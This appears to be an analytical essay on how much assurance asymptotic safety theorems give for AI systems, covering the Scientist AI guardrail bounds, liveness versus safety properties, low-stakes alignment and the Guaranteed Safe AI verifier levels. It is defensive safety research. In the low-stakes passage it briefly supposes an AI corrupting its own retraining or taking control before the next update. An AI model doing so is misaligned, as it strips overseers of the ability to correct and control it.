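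Like other limit results, this one doesn't give a time by which the system becomes safe. If A = 0.1 and a(P) = 0.09, then a(Qₜ) stays below 0.1 after some threshold. If a(P) is exactly 0.1, there may be no threshold, because a(Qₜ) could approach 0.1 from above and never reach it. The guardrail's cut-off causes a similar problem. If P puts a prediction exactly at the cut-off, the ideal guardrail withholds it, but a predictor with any error at all may release it. Calculating a threshold therefore requires a rate at which Qₜ approaches P and a margin between the cut-off and the values that occur.

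The paper has no such rate. Its Proposition 4.14 states that "there exists a training time" by which the predictor is rarely overconfident, meaning almost certain of something that has a lower probability under P. The proof assumes that Qₜ converges to P on most queries and concludes that the error is "eventually" small enough. No analysis of the proof can recover a specific training time, because the convergence is assumed without a rate.

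Bengio and colleagues reply that asymptotic accuracy guarantees are standard in learning theory. They propose to handle the remaining error by using conservative margins and withholding answers when uncertainty is high. But choosing a margin requires a bound on the error. For example, if the predictor can be wrong by two percentage points, an estimate of 0.5 per cent doesn't show that the posterior probability of harm is below 1 per cent.

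The condition a(P) ≤ A also needs a number. The guardrail limits each release separately, but many acceptable releases could add up to a large risk. If each of 1,000 releases raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the increases added, the total increase would be 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. Keeping the total within A = 0.1 would limit each release to an increase of 0.0001. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the guardrail rule doesn't guarantee this condition and that a concrete design must show how the increases combine.

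### A bound for every training step

A developer might stop training early, or training might pass through dangerous predictors on its way to P. Theorem 5.26 addresses this by bounding the probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor at step t:

probability of a dangerous predictor at step t ≤ C_bad · R_shell

The theorem groups predictors into *loss bands*, narrow ranges of the training loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the predictors are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can raise the share of dangerous predictors within a band. The theorem also requires that a single finite C_bad work for every band and every training step (Requirement 5.23). The proof then takes one line, since the share within each band is at most C_bad · R_shell and so the average over all bands is too.

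For example, if at most one random predictor in a million is dangerous in each band, and training raises the share at most a thousandfold, then the probability is at most 0.1 per cent at every step. The uncertainty is now in these two constants rather than in an unspecified training time.

The theorem is informative only if someone can show that C_bad is well below 1/R_shell. A finite C_bad is not enough. Suppose there are finitely many bands and, as the theorem also assumes, training never reaches a kind of predictor that had no chance of occurring at the start. We can then always set C_bad to 1 divided by the smallest nonzero share of dangerous predictors in any band. This satisfies the requirement, but it makes C_bad · R_shell at least 1, so the bound is vacuous.

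### Can anyone estimate the constants?

Bengio and colleagues state that neither constant can be computed directly in practice. For R_shell, they argue that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In their example, serious harm would require a mental-health chatbot's guardrail to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If 1 per cent of predictors made each mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

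This figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that the mistakes are independent, and the paper presents it only as an illustration. If a single misconception, such as underestimating the harm of slow manipulation, caused all 10,000 mistakes, the share could be as high as 1 per cent. The theorem allows for either case, but R_shell differs by a factor of 10¹⁹⁹⁹⁸ between the two.

Tests can more easily show that R_shell is too large than that it is small. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would refute a proposed value, but confirming with 99 per cent confidence that the share is below one in a million would take about 4.6 million random predictors from that band, all harmless. Random predictors almost never have a loss as low as a trained one's, so drawing more of them would not fill the bands that matter. Bengio and colleagues suggest that sampling methods from statistical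 physics might help.

Another appendix replaces the two constants with a more detailed bound for each band:

exp(K + K₀ + ln N − dΨ)

K measures how well the information available to training happens to single out dangerous predictors, K₀ measures how much the starting distribution favours them, and N is the number of patterns of mistakes that could cause the harm. The term dΨ measures how rare such patterns are among the d independent ways predictors in the band can differ from P.

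Suppose m of these d ways are relevant to the harm, and all directions are equally likely. Then, on average, m/d of a predictor's total squared deviation is relevant. If a predictor becomes dangerous at twice that share, the paper's formula gives dΨ ≈ 0.19m, however large d is. Bengio and colleagues expect K and ln N to be at most of the order of m. But if K and ln N add up to 0.2m, with K₀ = 0, the bound is above 1. If danger instead requires a fixed share, such as 2 per cent, then with m = 10,000 and d = 10⁹, dΨ is about 66 million, which leaves plenty of room for the other terms. So the argument depends on the constants omitted from "of the order of m", and on how large a deviation has to be before it is dangerous.

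C_bad is the missing number that matters most. Almost all random predictors may well be harmless, but training searches for predictors that are extremely rare at random, so a small R_shell is weak evidence about the predictor it finds. Bengio and colleagues answer that training rewards only accuracy, which gives the dangerous predictors within a band no advantage, so any concentration on them would have to come from an accidental correlation. They propose to look for such correlations by testing whether gradients and other information available to the training algorithm can predict which predictors with similar losses belong to a stand-in for the dangerous set. They offer the limit result as a fallback for readers who remain unconvinced, but that brings back the problem of an unknown training time.

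A developer could also bypass both constants by repeating the whole training process. If 459 independent runs produced no dangerous predictor, the developer could be 99 per cent confident that the probability of a run producing one is below 1 per cent. For a large model, that many runs would be extremely expensive. The developer would also need a test that reliably recognises a dangerous predictor, because a search that finds no harmful behaviour may have missed it.

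## How much assurance a guarantee gives with and without a bound

The limit result for Scientist AI guarantees a safe predictor after enough training, but doesn't specify how long that training takes. If a developer plans to run a system for, say, five years, the result alone doesn't rule out anything that could happen in that time.

### The argument from finite deployment

Suppose a theorem guarantees that an AI system causes no harm after some unspecified step N. A system that caused harm at each of its first billion steps and never again would satisfy the guarantee, so any possible record of a billion-step deployment is consistent with it.

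Stating the guarantee in terms of probability doesn't help, because "almost surely harmless from some step onwards" is consistent with any probability of harm, even 100 per cent, at each of the first billion steps.

Computer scientists classify properties of endless runs by whether a finite observation can refute them. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) explains that this is always possible for a violated *safety property* and never possible for a *liveness property*. "No harm from some step onwards" is a liveness property, even though it is about safety. Replacing "some step" with "step 1,000" makes it a safety property, because harm at step 1,001 would refute it. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) notes a similar change when a time limit is added to a promise that something good will happen.

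A guarantee that something will "eventually" hold sets no time limit, but designers tend to read it as "within some fixed time", according to *From Liveness to Promptness* (Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi, 2007). The paper's counterexample is a three-state system that starts in a good state and can stay there for any number of steps. If it leaves, it spends one step in a bad state and then remains in a good state forever. Every run is good from some step onwards, but no single number of steps is enough for all runs, so even after a million good steps an operator can't tell whether the bad one is still to come.

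Also knowing a minimum probability of leaving the first state at each step would give an explicit bound. If that probability is at least 10 per cent, the bad step is over within 45 steps with probability above 99 per cent.

### What the theorem is still worth

A theorem about the limit rules out a type of permanent flaw in a design, such as the endless switching between wrong theories that a prior of zero on the truth can cause. The developer then knows that collecting more data is worthwhile.

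A design that passes this test can still be the worse choice for a particular deployment. Suppose system A causes harm with probability 10⁻¹² at every step, independently of the past, and system B causes harm at each of the first million steps and never again. Only B is eventually harmless, since A almost surely causes harm infinitely often. Over a deployment of a million steps, though, A has about a one-in-a-million chance of causing any harm, while B causes harm at every step.

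A better defence of limit theorems is that one can often extract a bound from them. The conclusion may rule out nothing in a finite deployment, but the assumptions and the proof can rule out a great deal. For a finite list of theories, the guardrail's assumptions implied an explicit threshold before anyone calculated it.

The strength of the signal depends on the type of theorem. Kupferman and colleagues describe a logic in which a finite-state system that always reaches a good state must do so within as many steps as it has states. If it took longer, it would revisit a state and could then repeat the same loop forever. In another logic, which is more popular with users, there may be no bound at all, as the three-state system shows. They therefore add a "prompt eventually" operator, which requires one time limit for all runs, and show that checking it is in the same complexity class as the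 ordinary check. A developer can therefore have a computer test whether a finite-state model has a shared limit. For logical induction, however, no computable bound exists for provable sentences in general.

Limit theorems have also guided the design of algorithms whose convergence rates were proved later. Researchers relied on the Robbins–Siegmund theorem for about fifty years before Neri and Powell published a general quantitative version. Waiting for a rate before trying these algorithms would have delayed much useful work.

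Statisticians often rely on limits too. The blog post *The Puzzle of Asymptotic Argument* says that limit results imply nothing about finite data but often seem to describe it well. It proposes treating the limit as a model of the finite case, with details left out in the hope that they don't matter.

The central limit theorem suggests approximating the number of heads in 100 fair coin flips by a normal distribution. With the usual correction for whole numbers, this puts the chance of more than 60 heads at 1.79 per cent, close to the exact figure of 1.76 per cent. The approximation is much worse for the rare failures that a safety reviewer cares about. If an AI system fails at one task in 1,000, the chance of two or more failures in 100 tasks is 0.46 per cent, but the same approximation gives about 0.0005 per cent, which is roughly a thousand times too low.

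Defenders of limit theorems can also correctly point out that an explicit but vacuous bound excludes no more than an unspecified one. For a five-year deployment, a threshold with 370,000 digits is no better than no threshold, and a reviewer should give it no credit as evidence about those five years. A formula still helps the developer because it shows which quantities would have to change for the bound to be useful, such as the overlap between theories in the guardrail's formula.

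### Matching the bound to the stakes

Even a small, correct bound on the number of bad steps can give too little assurance, because it doesn't limit how much harm each one does. The three-state system has at most one bad step, which would be excellent for a spam filter but unacceptable for a system whose one bad step could destroy a power grid.

Paul Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. The debate safety case builds on this condition. It aims for a total loss of the order of ρk√T over T decisions, which is the first term of its loss bound. Here ρ is the largest possible loss from one decision, and k is the number of decisions between updates. The average loss per decision then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

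Suppose an average decision is worth £1 and k is 100. If a single decision can cost at most £10, then, ignoring constants, the loss falls to 1 per cent of the total value after 10 billion decisions. If a single decision can cost £1 million, this takes 10²⁰ decisions, or about 3 trillion years at one per second. Christiano says the bound is meaningful only when ρk is small compared with the total value at stake.

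The rate is also less certain than the formula suggests. Stochastic gradient descent satisfies a bound of this form when the loss function is convex (bowl-shaped), but neural networks have non-convex loss functions. Christiano gives reasons to expect similar behaviour in neural networks but doesn't prove it.

When stakes are low, a bound on the number of errors may be enough, even if it doesn't limit when they happen. For 1,024 equally probable theories, the error bound from Solomonoff prediction limited the expected number of large errors to about 350. If each costs at most £1,000, the expected total cost is at most £350,000. This assumes that early errors don't make later ones more expensive, so the AI must not be able to corrupt its own retraining or take control before the next update.

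A system can cause harm even when the stakes are low. Christiano warns that a situation can deteriorate through a thousand small changes, none of which people understand. Counting errors helps only if someone can recognise each of those changes as an error.

When a single error is irreversible, it no longer matters much when or how often errors occur. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that training for good average performance may not control rare events. An AI assistant might be safe in general, but suggesting even one action that led to large-scale harm would be catastrophic. A rate of metastability doesn't help either, because the disaster could come right after the stable stretch.

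High-stakes settings need a bound on the probability of any failure over the whole period, not just at each step. If the chance of failure is 0.1 per cent at every step and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 steps is 63 per cent. Ville's inequality is useful here because it covers all later steps at once.

A guarantee that starts at a threshold also doesn't cover the time before it. The CENTRY calculation limited the chance of another large violation to 1 per cent from step 69 onwards, so the operator would need some other protection during the first 68 steps. The pessimistic agent's guarantee starts at the first step, but it depends on an unknown prior weight.

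Sometimes an engineer can avoid thresholds by checking every step. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design with an advanced controller and a more conservative backup. A verifier looks at least two steps ahead and checks that the backup could still bring the system to safety. If the advanced controller is about to put the system in a state from which the backup couldn't do so, the backup takes over.

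By induction, a system that starts in a recoverable state stays recoverable if every permitted step leads to another recoverable state. Checking only two steps ahead can therefore support a guarantee for the whole run, as long as the verifier's model of the system is right and the backup works.

### How safety frameworks rank guarantees

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that safety-critical AI systems should come with quantitative guarantees. Their approach has three parts. A *world model* predicts the effects of the AI's actions, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* checks that the AI meets the specification according to the model. They rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10.

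| Level | What the verifier does | Type of guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | gives no quantitative guarantee | none |
| 1–5 | runs tests, from informal trials to automated searches that use the AI's internal states | test results only |
| 6 | uses probabilistic inference that would cover every possible input if it ran forever | limit only |
| 7 | adds a search that starts where failures seem most likely | limit only |
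| 8 | adds a formula for how much it has covered at a given time | known rate |
| 9 | gives an upper bound that the true probability of failure cannot exceed | explicit bound |
| 10 | adds a proof short enough for people to read and check | explicit bound |

Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10, which excludes verifiers that are correct in the limit but have no known convergence rate. However, their formal definition of a guaranteed safe system also accepts an "asymptotic guarantee", so a system could meet the definition without any numerical bound for a finite deployment. A reviewer should therefore also ask which level the verifier reaches.

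At levels 6 and 7, an estimate can miss a whole region of possible outcomes. Suppose a sampling algorithm moves from one outcome to the next, and harmful outcomes make up 1 per cent of the probability. If it starts among the harmless outcomes and has a one-in-a-trillion chance per step of moving to a harmful one, its risk estimate will almost certainly still be zero after a million steps, even though the estimate converges to the correct 1 per cent as the number of steps goes to infinity.

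*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the framework, also ranks such estimates below sound bounds for this reason. It adds that their trustworthiness at least increases steadily with computing power. Convergence alone doesn't ensure a steady increase, since an estimate can start near the truth by luck and move away before returning.

The levels rank types of guarantee, not how strong a guarantee is in a particular case. A verifier that always answers "at most 100 per cent" is never wrong, so it would qualify for level 9. At level 8, covering 99.9999 per cent of a trillion states still leaves a million unchecked. The probability of harm also depends on how likely the system is to reach those states, and an adversary may steer it there.

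ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, adopted the scale in its programme on guaranteed safe AI. The programme's first thesis, from February 2024, focused on sound bounds. A revised version, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), widened the machine-learning part to include estimates with "merely asymptotic correctness guarantees" if they incorporate adversarial training. This corresponds to levels 7 to 9, and methods at level 6 could serve as components.

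Dalrymple was unsure whether AI could find enough formal proofs, so the programme also considered using the record of a randomised algorithm's run as a certificate. A verifier checks that the random numbers came from a trusted public source and that the algorithm followed its rules. If the algorithm is correct only in the limit, this check shows that the run was valid but not that it was long enough.

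ARIA has since dropped the part of the programme this decision applied to. In November 2025 it stopped selecting a team for the machine-learning work. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that Dalrymple, then the programme's director, expected frontier models to gain many of the necessary capabilities anyway.

The current thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), confirms the cancellation and moves the £18 million set aside for that work to tools for mathematical modelling and formal verification. It emphasises certificates that are much easier to check than to find, and no longer mentions the verifier levels or estimates that are correct only in the limit. ARIA's stated reasons concern the pace of AI progress and the prospects for international agreement, so the change does not reflect a judgement about asymptotic guarantees.

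### When the assumptions are the weaker part

Critics of guaranteed safe AI object that wrong assumptions about the world are a much bigger problem than the lack of an explicit bound. One of their examples is NASA's Perseverance lander. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but the guarantee did not cover a defective transistor or the physical process of landing on Mars.

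Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Testing is no exception. They give the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without human intervention, from which one might infer a failure rate below one in a million miles. That inference may no longer hold if people start driving more aggressively around such vehicles. (The evidence is also weaker than it sounds. At exactly one failure per million miles, a clean record of that length has a probability of 37 per cent.)

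The model can be inexact. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends a *sound overapproximation*, a model that allows for everything that could happen and perhaps more. For example, it might specify only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. Anything proved for all the possibilities in the model then also holds in reality. A monitor can compare the model with incoming data and switch to a backup if they don't match.

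A comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* dismisses the idea that anyone will find sound overapproximations that aren't vacuous, and adds that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. The first objection is serious, because a model that allows anything to happen is always sound but proves nothing. The second is weaker, because the guarantee depends on the model and a monitor checks that the model still fits. But the monitor has to detect a mismatch before any irreversible action.

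We can compare the two sources of risk directly. If δ bounds the probability of failure when the assumptions hold, then

probability of failure ≤ probability that the assumptions are wrong + δ

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the assumptions are wrong. With δ at 1 per cent, the bound is 11 per cent. Reducing δ to one in a million lowers the bound only to 10.0001 per cent, so the critics are right that further work on the mathematics would be largely wasted.

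If the theorem gives no value for the threshold, it provides no δ below 100 per cent for a finite deployment, so the bound on the total risk is vacuous even if the assumptions are certain to be true. A smaller δ is therefore needed even when there is a large risk that the assumptions are wrong, although that risk is a reason to stop refining δ once it is small enough.

An explicit bound also shows how accurate the assumptions have to be. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. A policy that is provably safe according to the model is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and each step takes one second, this bound stays above 99 per cent for just under three hours. After a year it is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, which gives practically no assurance. To keep the bound at 99 per cent for the year,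 ε would have to be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

For this reason, a shorter deployment can support a stronger claim. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for guarantees with a finite time horizon, and the later reply to critics suggests that a system should shut down or enter a safe mode when that period ends unless it passes verification again. Repeating the proof with the same world model would not correct errors in that model, so the new verification also has to use what people have learned about the world in the meantime.

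### A checklist for a reviewer

A reviewer can use the table to decide how much a developer may claim. Every claim depends on the theorem's assumptions, and δ is the failure probability the bound allows.

| What the developer has | What the developer may claim |
|---|---|
| No threshold stated | The design has no permanent flaw of the type the theorem rules out. This implies nothing about any date. |
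| A computable bound that nobody has calculated | An algorithm can produce a number from the stated inputs. The number may be too large to matter. |
| A bound on the number of errors, without dates | Total damage is limited, if single errors are tolerable and their costs have a known limit. |
| A formula that contains an unknown quantity | The system is safe from a certain step if the quantity has the assumed value. The developer should show how other values change the result. |
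| A number beyond the end of the deployment | Nothing about this deployment. |
| A number within the deployment, not yet reached | The probability of failure after that step is at most δ. Until then, the system needs other protection. |
| A number stated and reached, with assumptions unchecked | The probability of failure from now on is at most δ, but only if the assumptions hold. |
| A number stated, reached and checked | The probability of failure is at most δ plus the remaining chance that an assumption is wrong, for the harm and period that the bound covers. |
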